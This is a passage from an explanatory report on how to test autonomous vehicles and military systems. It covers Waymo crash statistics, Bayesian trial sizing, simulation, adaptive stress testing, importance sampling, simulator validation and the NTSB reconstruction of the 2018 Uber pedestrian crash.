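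Outside researchers used a different method and found a similar result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined the crash reports that American regulators require from operators of driverless cars. Because the rules covered trivial contacts that no ordinary driver would report, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

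Those cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles of driving. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles over 222 billion miles. The driverless rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

Results for categories with fewer crashes remained uncertain. Waymo's three crashes with cyclists gave a ratio of 1.19, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer for cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous. With more than five times the mileage, Waymo now reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, against 65 expected from human drivers.

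Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers. Human drivers in those areas were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

### Which human drivers?

In San Francisco, the estimated safety benefit depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had. Teoh and colleagues' rates imply a reduction of about 76 per cent in injury crashes, and of only 35 per cent in all the crashes they counted. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland, but the cars worked mainly in the dense city. In Phoenix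 the corresponding rates are 1.95 and 1.33, a gap about as large as the correction for unreported injuries alone would produce. Much of the disagreement over San Francisco therefore probably comes from the choice of streets. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes people report may also explain the weaker San Francisco result.

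A broader complaint, in that article's headline, is that the average human driver is too low a standard. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not make a fleet "safe", though the comparison does show whether replacing typical drivers would reduce crashes. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

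Comparing Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars partly controls for modern safety equipment. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent lower than those of the overall driving population and 90 per cent lower than those of drivers in the latest cars. Modern safety equipment in the human-driven cars therefore made little difference to the result.

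Some of the reduction in injuries comes from driverless taxis often travelling empty, not from driving skill. Teoh and colleagues found nobody aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Jang (2026) estimated the effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using crashes from several companies. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of the human-driven crashes in the comparison and 28 per cent of the driverless ones, but the driverless share rose to 44 per cent when only cars with people inside were counted. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity, but they do not explain the lower number of crashes. Waymo also points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anybody is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

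There is much less evidence for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that operators must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. Jang could include the other companies by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but also can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, and in rear-end crashes the driverless car was usually the one in front.

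There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes and injuries than ordinary drivers in the places they serve. That evidence covers city streets with little or no snow, and it combines miles from many software versions, assuming that older miles are still informative about the current one. It also became available only after the cars had entered service. An army buying a few dozen supply vehicles for unfamiliar villages cannot collect 271 million miles of driving data before using them.

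### Counting evidence from outside the trials

The failure-free rule leaves out what engineers may know before the first trial from analysing the design, testing the parts, running simulations or watching an earlier model at work. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results. Engineers start with a prior, their estimate of how probable various failure rates are, and revise those probabilities as results come in.

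The answer can depend on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian methods reduce this problem by requiring only one or two statements that engineers can defend. The analyst then calculates the result for the least favourable prior that fits those statements.

In the RAND example, suppose engineers can justify 90 per cent confidence that the fleet's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, but claim nothing about the other 10 per cent. In the least favourable case, the fleet's rate is either exactly a tenth of the human rate or just above the human rate, where a clean record is least useful for telling a bad fleet from a good one. The engineers start with odds of 9 to 1 that the fleet is good. If h is the human fatality rate per mile, n miles without a death multiply those odds by e^(0.9hn), because a good fleet is more likely to produce such a record.

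To be 95 per cent confident, the engineers need odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to multiply their starting odds by 2.1. That takes about 76 million miles instead of 275 million.

The reduction in miles depends on the engineers' 90 per cent prior confidence being justified. If the earlier evidence justified only 50 per cent, the same 76 million miles would leave them 68 per cent confident, while they believed they had reached 95. If they started from 50 per cent, they would need about 300 million miles, slightly more than the ordinary rule requires, because the method assumes the worst case wherever they have made no claim. The shorter trial is also less likely to expose a mistaken prior. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 44 per cent chance of completing 76 million miles without a death, compared with 5 per cent for 275 million.

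Road trials cannot supply the prior either, because showing directly that a fleet has a tenth of the human fatality rate would take about 2.75 billion miles without a death. The engineers have to base their confidence on other evidence, such as a design analysis or a simulation, and they must not count the same trials in both the prior and the test.

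## How far can simulation replace live trials?

Simulated driving is cheap, and nobody is hurt when it goes wrong. A computer can simulate the driverless supply vehicle passing millions of pedestrians, on ice or with a failing sensor, before the army risks a live trial. Engineers could also use the results as the earlier evidence required for a Bayesian argument. How much they can learn about the real vehicle from these results depends on which parts of the trial were real.

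### From software to the road

Testers usually approach live trials in stages, replacing simulated parts with real ones.

| Stage | What is real | What testers can examine | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation that supplies a list of objects | Planning software | Reasoning and selecting, over a huge number of encounters | Perceiving, because the simulator tells the software what is there |
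| Simulation that supplies artificial sensor data | Perception and planning software | All three stages | Errors that come from real glare, mud or rain |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The vehicle's own computer as well, wired to the simulator | Whether decisions arrive in time | How the vehicle moves on real ground |
| Mixed live and virtual | The whole vehicle, on a track with simulated traffic | Selecting an action and carrying it out | Whether the sensors detect real people and vehicles |
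| Live trial | Everything | The full cycle | Encounters that are rare or too dangerous to stage |

The Department of Defense calls a simulation "constructive" if simulated people operate the simulated systems, and "virtual" if real people do. It advises testers to begin with mostly constructive tests and add virtual and live parts as the system matures. Aircraft programmes can also test the decision software on a series of aircraft. The software might first fly a simulated aircraft, then a small drone, then the X-62A, a fighter adapted for such tests, and finally the aircraft it will fly in service. Testing its decisions on the earlier aircraft carries less risk, but they may handle differently from the final one.

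Simulation can also be slow. The department warns that some decision software runs only in real time, so a faster computer doesn't shorten the test. A hundred million one-minute encounters, nearly all of them uneventful, would then take 190 years on one machine, or about ten weeks on a thousand.

### Searching for failures

Testers can use an algorithm to look for faults. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes one that searches for the most likely sequence of events ending in a failure.

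Suppose the supply vehicle is approaching the woman on the verge. The algorithm resets the simulator to this starting point before every attempt. At each time step it picks a disturbance, such as a change in her speed or an error in a laser reading. The simulator moves forward one step and returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the vehicle has hit her. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, a 2019 paper on the method, defines the task as choosing the disturbances a₀, …, aₜ to

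maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here s₀ to sₜ are the successive states of the simulation, and E is the set of states that count as failures.

The algorithm learns by trial and error from a score. It loses points for improbable disturbances and for attempts that end without a collision. A crash that requires the woman to sprint into the road, with a probability of one in 10,000, would score worse than a crash that requires three independent sensor errors with a probability of one in ten each, or one in 1,000 together. Over many attempts, the algorithm produces the more probable crash more often. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes an optional term that distinguishes between harmless attempts, so a near miss can score better than an uneventful encounter.

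The method does not require access to the vehicle's code. Lee used it on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions and found likely sequences of events leading to a near miss in mid-air. A second version looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not, which would help testers compare an upgrade with its predecessor. Testers can also use the search to test perception, as in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), where the disturbances are changes to the camera images.

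Koren and Corso (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. The total probability of failure can still be much higher. A thousand separate routes to a crash, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to about one in a thousand. The bound also assumes that the algorithm found the most likely failure, which trial and error does not guarantee.

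The crashes it finds may not be useful either. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the original method tends to produce crashes that no vehicle could have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. When they built knowledge of driving into the search, it found a wider range of failures. Realism remains a concern. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists biases in how existing simulations produce dangerous encounters, and uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated road users.

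Boundary search instead maps where safe behaviour ends. Testers run a scattered set of cases, fit a simple statistical model to the results, and place the next runs where the outcome changes sharply between neighbouring cases. After several rounds, most runs lie close to the boundary. The Department of Defense recommends such tools for choosing where to hold live trials. They can still miss an isolated pocket of bad behaviour between two cases that went well, so testers need to keep some runs scattered.

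### Estimating a rare failure rate

To estimate a failure rate, testers again need random encounters, drawn this time from the natural distribution f, which gives the probability of each encounter x in real use. If I(x) is 1 when the vehicle fails and 0 when it does not, the estimate from N runs is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from f

Testers can estimate the probability p of a rare failure by running N simulations and calculating the fraction that fail. The typical relative error of this estimate is about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, the testers need about 100 million runs.

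Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing encounters from a different distribution, g, in which failures are common. Each failure then counts for less, according to how much more often g produces that encounter than f does:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from g

Suppose g makes every failure 10,000 times as likely, raising the probability of failure from one in a million to one in a hundred. Each failure then has the weight f/g = 1/10,000. The testers still need about 100 failures, but they now get them in about 10,000 runs. If 100 runs fail, the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. At a minute each, the runs take a week on a single computer.

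The average of such estimates is correct as long as g can produce every encounter in which the vehicle might fail, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million risk comes from low sun, which the testers know about, and half from a fault that nobody suspects. They choose a g that produces the low-sun failure once in a hundred runs and the unsuspected one once in a million. In 10,000 runs, they have a 99 per cent chance of never seeing the second failure. They would report about half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10 per cent. If the second failure appeared once, its large weight would push the estimate to about 50 times the true rate.

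*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) identifies such uneven weights as a main way the method can fail. Drawing some of the runs from f itself is one safeguard, which *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines with a search for failures. If half of the runs come from f, no weight can exceed 2. This limits the damage from a poor choice of g, but an unsuspected one-in-a-million failure would still be just as hard to see in 10,000 runs.

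### Results from simulated traffic

The best-known demonstration is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built simulated traffic from recordings of human drivers, then trained a neural network to decide when a car near the vehicle being tested should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Otherwise, the surrounding cars drove as people do. The network was rewarded for reducing the variance of the estimated crash rate, so it learned to provoke crashes that were informative about the true rate. Such training had been impractical because almost every moment of driving is irrelevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues discarded the irrelevant moments, which made up 99.3 per cent of all time steps in one comparison.

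On a simulated two-lane motorway, a driving program crashed in 1.58 of every ten million 400-metre drives through ordinary traffic. Estimating that rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million drives. With the trained traffic, the same estimate took an average of 91,000 drives, about 2,100 times fewer, and the weighted results agreed with those from ordinary traffic.

The trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more frequent, so the reduction in testing was only a tenth of what perfectly even weights would have given, but it was still large enough to make physical tests possible. Feng and colleagues drove a real car on two test tracks while its software responded to simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. The car's brakes and steering were real, but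 there were no other physical vehicles for its sensors to detect.

Some of the same researchers have since developed the method into a proposed independent safety test. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Autoware, an open-source driving program, on simulated city streets. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. In a separate test of 14 basic driving skills, Autoware passed six. When a pedestrian crossed away from a marked crossing, it hit them in 79 per cent of cases. Testing also exposed unexpected stops at some roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then corrected.

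For a program that crashes every 330 miles, about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation without importance sampling would have given the crash rate to within roughly 10 per cent. Importance sampling is most useful for a vehicle that is already nearly as safe as a human driver, but the estimate then depends much more on how accurate the simulated traffic is.

### Does anyone know the natural distribution?

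The doubt that Sparrow and colleagues raised about random road trials also applies to importance sampling, because testers can't calculate the weights if nobody knows f. They can still search for failures without knowing f.

Driving researchers have two replies. The first is that f has to describe less than Sparrow and colleagues suggest. Their state space includes the machine's memory and internal condition, and nobody could write down a probability for each internal state. A simulator that runs the actual software produces those states, so testers only need probabilities for the starting conditions and for what happens outside the vehicle.

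The second reply is that traffic can be measured. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their version of f partly from recordings of how drivers accelerate and change lanes. For one of the skill tests alone, they extracted 11,701 examples of a car cutting in. Such recordings contain too few crashes to learn from, so the researchers gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle for a while. They then adjusted the probabilities of different human errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the mix in police statistics.

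The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had already tuned the model to crash data, which makes this close match less impressive. Predicting the crash rate of a city whose data were not used in the tuning would be a harder test. The researchers also had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds and waiting times to compare with the simulated ones. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their own simulation covered moving vehicles and the shape of the road but left out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks.

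For ordinary traffic, the objection is too strong, because researchers can estimate a useful part of f and see which parts are missing. Errors in f still carry over directly into the estimated failure rate. If pedestrians step out in low sun three times as often as the testers assumed, the true failure rate from that cause is three times their estimate.

Combat has no equivalent of the traffic recordings. Armies have few records of how people behave around a driverless supply vehicle under fire, and records from one war may be a poor guide to the next enemy. The enemy also chooses the encounters, which is a more serious difficulty. If enemy soldiers discover that the vehicle stops for cardboard figures, they will put more of them in its way. How often the vehicle meets each situation then depends on its weaknesses, and changes as the enemy learns about them.

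Testers can still report how often the vehicle fails under each set of conditions without assuming how likely those conditions are. They can also recalculate the overall failure rate for several assumed enemies by reweighting the same runs. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) suggests measuring the volume of dangerous scenarios, which is the share of the space of possible encounters that they fill. This avoids estimating how likely each encounter is, but in effect it gives every encounter the same importance, and even a small dangerous region is enough for an enemy who can steer the vehicle into it. Searching for the worst cases is therefore more informative than any average when the vehicle faces an opponent.

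### Checking the simulator

Even a perfect f is of little use if the simulated vehicle behaves differently from the real one. Testers check for this by running a live trial, reproducing its starting conditions in the simulator, and comparing the results. The Department of Defense advises them to compare the spread as well as the average. A simulated lorry and a real one might both stop in 35 metres on average, while the real distances range from 30 to 44 metres and the simulated ones from 34 to 36. The simulator would match the average but produce none of the dangerously long stops.

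Testers need to check separately whether perception software performs the same on simulated images as on real ones. They can record a real drive, rebuild the scene in the simulator, and run the same software on both sets of images. If it detects a pedestrian at the roadside in the simulated images but misses her in the real ones, the simulation makes detection too easy. An image can look convincing to a person and still lack the sensor noise or reflections that cause the mistake.

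Robotics researchers have recently made many such comparisons, mostly with robot arms, because an arm can attempt a task hundreds of times without endangering anyone. They test several policies (the trained software that chooses the robot's actions) and check whether the simulator ranks them correctly. *SimFoundry* (2026) sets out two common measures. Correlation shows whether simulated scores rise in line with real ones. Mean maximum rank violation shows how far apart the misordered policies are in real performance. Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 78 and 40 per cent of real attempts. If the simulator swaps the first two, the average violation is 1.3 points. If it swaps the last two, the average is about 25.

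Simulators vary widely in how well their results match real trials. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot, using five control policies, 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. On a scale where 1 means the simulator ranked the policies in the same order as the real trials and 0 means the rankings were unrelated, the simulators averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. The simulator that averaged 0.58 ranked the policies perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but scored 0 when they changed the lighting or blurred the image. Testers therefore have to validate a simulator for each use.

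The best of the three simulators also reproduced the real robot's pattern of failures, in which unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble, followed by changes in layout. Briefly training each policy further on simulated data raised that simulator's score from 0.70 to 0.88, but the testers were then examining a modified version of each policy.

### Simulators that learn from data

Engineers build conventional simulators from explicit rules of physics. A generative simulator, or world model, learns from recordings to predict the sensor data, usually video, that will follow each action. It can produce realistic scenes without anyone modelling every detail by hand. But it is also a learned component, so its reliability is uncertain, like that of the system it is used to test.

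*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for such simulators. At the lowest level, the video merely looks plausible. The next three levels require that the simulator respond to the vehicle's actions, that it have stated limits on the conditions and length of time for which it is valid, and that its errors be distinguishable from the vehicle's. At the highest level, measurements show that success in simulation predicts success in reality.

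Of two driving models tested on the lower levels, the one with the better score for video quality followed commands such as "turn left" in only 33 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for the other and 12.5 per cent expected by chance. On average, the simulated vehicle stayed within half a lane's width of its commanded path for 1.6 seconds in the first model and 3.2 seconds in the second. At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers about 44 metres in 3.2 seconds, which is enough to simulate one emergency manoeuvre but far too short to simulate a delivery.

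Oefinger and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data, which record what human drivers did. A faulty vehicle may do things that people almost never do, such as braking hard on an empty road, and the data contain few examples of what happens next. The model's predictions are therefore least reliable for the unusual behaviour that testers most want to examine. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that such models often perform much worse in conditions unlike their training data.

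The measured gaps are smaller for robot arms doing familiar tasks. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilds a real workspace as a simulation. The simulation ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, but most of its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *WorldComposer* (2026), which generates varied scenes resembling a real one, reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the correlation was strong on all four tasks, although the starting positions came from the range on which the simulator had trained.

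*RoboWorld* (2026) nearly reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies in 100 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, with another AI model scoring the attempts. *PrimeSim* (2026) reported the smallest gap, 2.8 points on average, but measured it against a conventional simulator, whose own error relative to the real world is additional. A rival world model in the same test underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points.

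These simulators are already good enough to help developers choose between versions, which only requires ranking them correctly, but deciding whether to put a vehicle into service requires knowing the failure rate itself. The policies in the *PrimeSim* comparison succeeded in 29 to 85 per cent of attempts, so failures were common and 300 runs per policy were enough to measure the gap. For a one-in-a-million failure, testers would have almost no live cases to compare with the simulated ones, and checking the simulator's rate directly would take as many live trials as the simulator was supposed to save.

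Testers can use live trials to check the parts of a simulator's estimate rather than the whole. Live trials can show how far a supply vehicle slides on wet gravel, how often its cameras lose a pedestrian in low sun, and how suddenly people step off a verge. Each of these is common enough to measure. The simulator then combines the measurements to simulate the rare case in which all three go wrong together, and the result is only as good as its model of how the three interact.

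## How can testers find out why the system acted as it did?

If a simulated supply vehicle hits a pedestrian, its developers have to know why before they can fix the fault. The camera software may have missed her, the prediction software may have misjudged her path, or the planner may have braked too late. Each fault needs a different fix, but testers can't tell them apart just by watching the vehicle.

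Successful trials raise a similar problem. Suppose the vehicle stops for a person in all fifty trials. It may have recognised people, or it may have responded to the bright vests that all the range staff were wearing. If testers can't tell which, they don't know whether it will stop for a villager in a dark coat.

### Four uses of an explanation

Haugh and colleagues distinguish four purposes for an explanation. Diagnosis finds the cause of unwanted behaviour, and prediction forecasts what the system will do in given circumstances. Bounding establishes the limits within which the system is dependable. The fourth is trust, because people work better with a machine when they feel they understand why it acts as it does. Each purpose may need its own kind of explanation.

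Suppose the supply vehicle sometimes brakes hard for the shadows of trees. To correct this, an engineer has to trace the error to a particular part of the software, and perhaps to the images used to train it. A tester who only wants to predict the braking can use a rule such as "it brakes for wide, dark shapes when the sun is low", though that rule would not tell the engineer what to change. A commander needs a limit on use, such as keeping the vehicle off tree-lined roads near sunset. The driver of the vehicle behind needs something she can take in at a glance, so the engineer's trace would be useless to her.

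The US defence research agency DARPA therefore used several measures in its programme on explainable AI, including how satisfied people were with an explanation and how well it helped them diagnose faults or predict behaviour. A person may be satisfied with an explanation that does not help her predict what the system will do.

### The Uber crash, stage by stage

The investigation into a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what a full diagnosis involves. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the test car's records. The car, a Volvo that Uber had modified, was travelling at about 44 miles an hour on a lit road at night. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any marked crossing.

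| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path | The radar detected her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | The laser scanner detected her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Nowhere and along the next lane, alternately | No response |
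| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible; the software held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software planned to slow gradually |
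| 0.02 | No change | No change | The safety driver began to steer |

The sensors worked. The radar detected the woman from more than 100 metres away, and the software tracked her until the crash. The perception error was in classification, because the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

That error mattered so much because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class. It used those positions to predict movement, along with a typical goal for the class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. After each change, it had no record that she had been moving steadily across the road, and treated her as stationary or as about to travel along a lane. The designers had also not included crossing outside a marked crossing among a pedestrian's possible goals.

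The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, so that a false alarm would not cause a violent stop. The safety driver got no alert when the pause began. When it ended, permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. In that case, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently, not to brake hard to soften the impact.

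Police estimated that the car could have braked at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have stopped from 43 miles an hour in about 21 metres, and the woman was roughly 22 metres away when the pause began. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at much less than the 39 miles an hour at which it did.

The safety driver was the remaining safeguard. She had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the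 impact.

Before these findings appeared, Sparrow and colleagues had suggested that the cause might be misclassification, a wrong prediction or a deliberate decision to leave braking to the driver. The records show elements of all three. The "bicycle" label became dangerous through its effect on the next stage, but a test of the classifier alone might have counted it as a minor mistake, since a car should avoid cyclists too.

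### What the outcomes did not show

Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, its cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. A tester who had only those totals would have had little reason to suspect the path prediction. Safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside marked crossings, but the flaw would have mattered mainly when the system kept changing an object's classification and nobody intervened.

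The car slowed from 44.6 to 39 miles an hour in the last 2.5 seconds. According to the records, it began slowing because its route turned right at the next junction, a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before the impact. The car's speed alone would also have misled an investigator, because the drop looks like a late reaction to the woman.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and remove the one-second pause. When the company simulated the crash with a later version, the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is encouraging, but the simulation tested several changes at once, so it doesn't show which of them were needed to avoid the crash. It also repeated the case that had prompted the changes, so it doesn't show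 how the software would handle other cases.

Sparrow and colleagues recommend sorting shortcomings into those that developers can repair, those they can reduce only by making something else worse, and those they have to accept. Discarding the earlier positions was a fault that Uber could repair. The pause was a trade-off because it reduced needless hard braking but increased the risk of braking too late. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing it, but by then it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour. The trade-off may therefore return at higher speeds.

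### Recording a machine's decisions

Testers can use cognitive instrumentation, which measures and records the internal states of the decision-making software, much as engineers routinely measure the temperature and pressure inside an engine. To locate a fault, testers need to know the inputs and outputs of each stage of the decision process.

To check perception, testers record the sensor data and the resulting changes to the software's world model, then compare that model with an independent record of where people and vehicles were. To check reasoning, they examine whether the software's predictions follow from the world model. To check selection, they need a record of the actions the software considered and the priorities it applied. A choice is bad if it conflicts with the mission's priorities even though the world model and predictions were correct.

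Even a world model with no false entries can omit something the system needs to know. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that uses the grip of its wheels to decide how to brake. On ice, it might also need to know the temperature or the recent weather. Testers who compared its world model with reality would find no error, because the model has no entry for the missing fact. They have to experiment to discover such gaps, preferably early, since fixing one may require a new sensor.

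Porter and colleagues want each system to record its own inputs, outputs and intermediate results. Human observers can't replace these records, because two encounters that look identical to a person can give the software different inputs. Porter and colleagues warn that a predictable system may therefore appear to behave randomly in an observer's notes.

Recording everything is rarely practical. Uber's car had eleven cameras in its driving system. If each produced 30 images a second, with two million pixels per image and three bytes per pixel, the uncompressed video alone would fill about 7 terabytes an hour. Storage hardware adds weight and uses space and power, which are limited on a small drone, and few radio links could transmit that much data. Engineers can instead keep a short rolling record and save it whenever the vehicle brakes hard or a person takes over. That would preserve the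 data from a crash like the one in Tempe, but would lose the data from an error that had no visible result.

Porter and colleagues suggest recording many internal states early in testing and fewer once testers know which ones matter, while still being able to add others for an investigation. They also propose built-in infrastructure that would record data during trials, exercises and missions, then store and transmit it securely. An enemy with access to the data might work out how the system makes decisions, or corrupt its training or evaluation by altering the data.

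More data does not necessarily make a decision easier to understand. A complete list of a neural network's internal values is too complex to follow, while a small selection may omit the cause. The Department of Defense still described cognitive instrumentation as an emerging method in 2025, seven years after the IDA studies called for it. The department warns that the method may not make AI components understandable and acknowledges that resources for it are lacking.

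### Building a model of the decisions

Testers can use records to explain a particular event, but to extend results to untested cases, they need a general account of which information drives the system's decisions and how. Porter and colleagues call this a decision model and propose that testers obtain, verify and validate one before relying on it.

How testers obtain the model depends on how the system is built. If its parts exchange readable information, such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, moving left", testers can get much of the model from the design. Uber's software, for example, had a rule that erased an object's history when its classification changed. A tester who knew this rule could have predicted that an object whose classification kept changing would appear stationary, and then staged a trial with a dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed road.

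A single large neural network has no steps that testers can read, so they have to vary its inputs and map the effects on its outputs. This takes many realistic inputs. Recordings are a good source for software that only classifies images, but they work poorly for a machine that chooses what to look at. For example, a drone that is unsure about an object might fly closer, and a recording cannot show the view from there.

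A simulator can supply that view, but the problem is circular. Testers use the simulator to find out what the network responds to, but they need to know that already to check that the simulator includes all of it. Porter and colleagues recommend working in cycles. Testers use simulation results to help justify permission for limited live trials, then use the live results to correct both the simulator and the decision model.

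Designers can make it easier to find out why a system acted as it did by building it from several networks with readable information passing between them. Testers can then feed artificial inputs into each network alone, and then into longer and longer chains of networks. Testing chains is important because a small error in one part can grow in the next, as it did in Uber's car.

Testers can reject some designs from the decision model alone. If a vehicle finds the edge of the road by looking for painted lines, testers know it will fail on a gravel road without driving it there. If the model looks sound, they derive predictions from it and look for cases that would prove it wrong.

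The most useful trials are those where two plausible explanations of the system's behaviour predict different results. A couple of trials, one with a person in a dark coat and one with a vest hanging on a post, would show whether the supply vehicle recognises people or vests. More trials with staff in bright vests would not, because both explanations predict the same result. Testers then check whether the remaining explanation holds in realistic conditions.

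Porter and colleagues want testers to look for unpredictable behaviour rather than bad behaviour. Users can often plan around a weakness they can predict. If a vehicle succeeds where the model predicted it would fail, the model is wrong, and its other predictions become less credible.

The approach suits modular systems best. For a large network, a model simple enough to understand may fail in rare cases, and a model that reproduces every case may be as hard to understand as the network. Porter and colleagues accept that a model only has to be useful, and that testing can disprove it but never prove it. A decision model therefore reduces the coverage problem without removing it, and it lets testers aim their trials at specific ways the model might be wrong.

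### Explanations that look right

Feature attribution is one way to examine a network whose logic nobody can read. It scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. For images, the scores are often shown as a saliency map, which highlights the influential areas. If the map for a correctly detected pedestrian highlights only her vest, testers have good reason to check whether the network would mistake a vest on a post for a person.

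The map may look sensible without describing the network, however. Testers can check by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects its learning should change completely. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018, several common methods passed, but others, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map as before because they were mostly outlining edges in the picture. Passing the check does not prove that a highlighted area caused the decision. Testers can examine that more directly by covering the vest in the image and seeing whether the detection disappears, although the covered patch may itself disrupt detection.

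Researchers also try to interpret a network's internal states. They can train a small program, called a probe, to tell from those states whether an image contains a pedestrian. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it to decide when to brake. To test that, they can alter the relevant internal state and see whether the vehicle still brakes. In 2020, Porter and colleagues described linking image features to parts of a network as extremely labour-intensive, with mixed success.

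### When a system writes down its reasons

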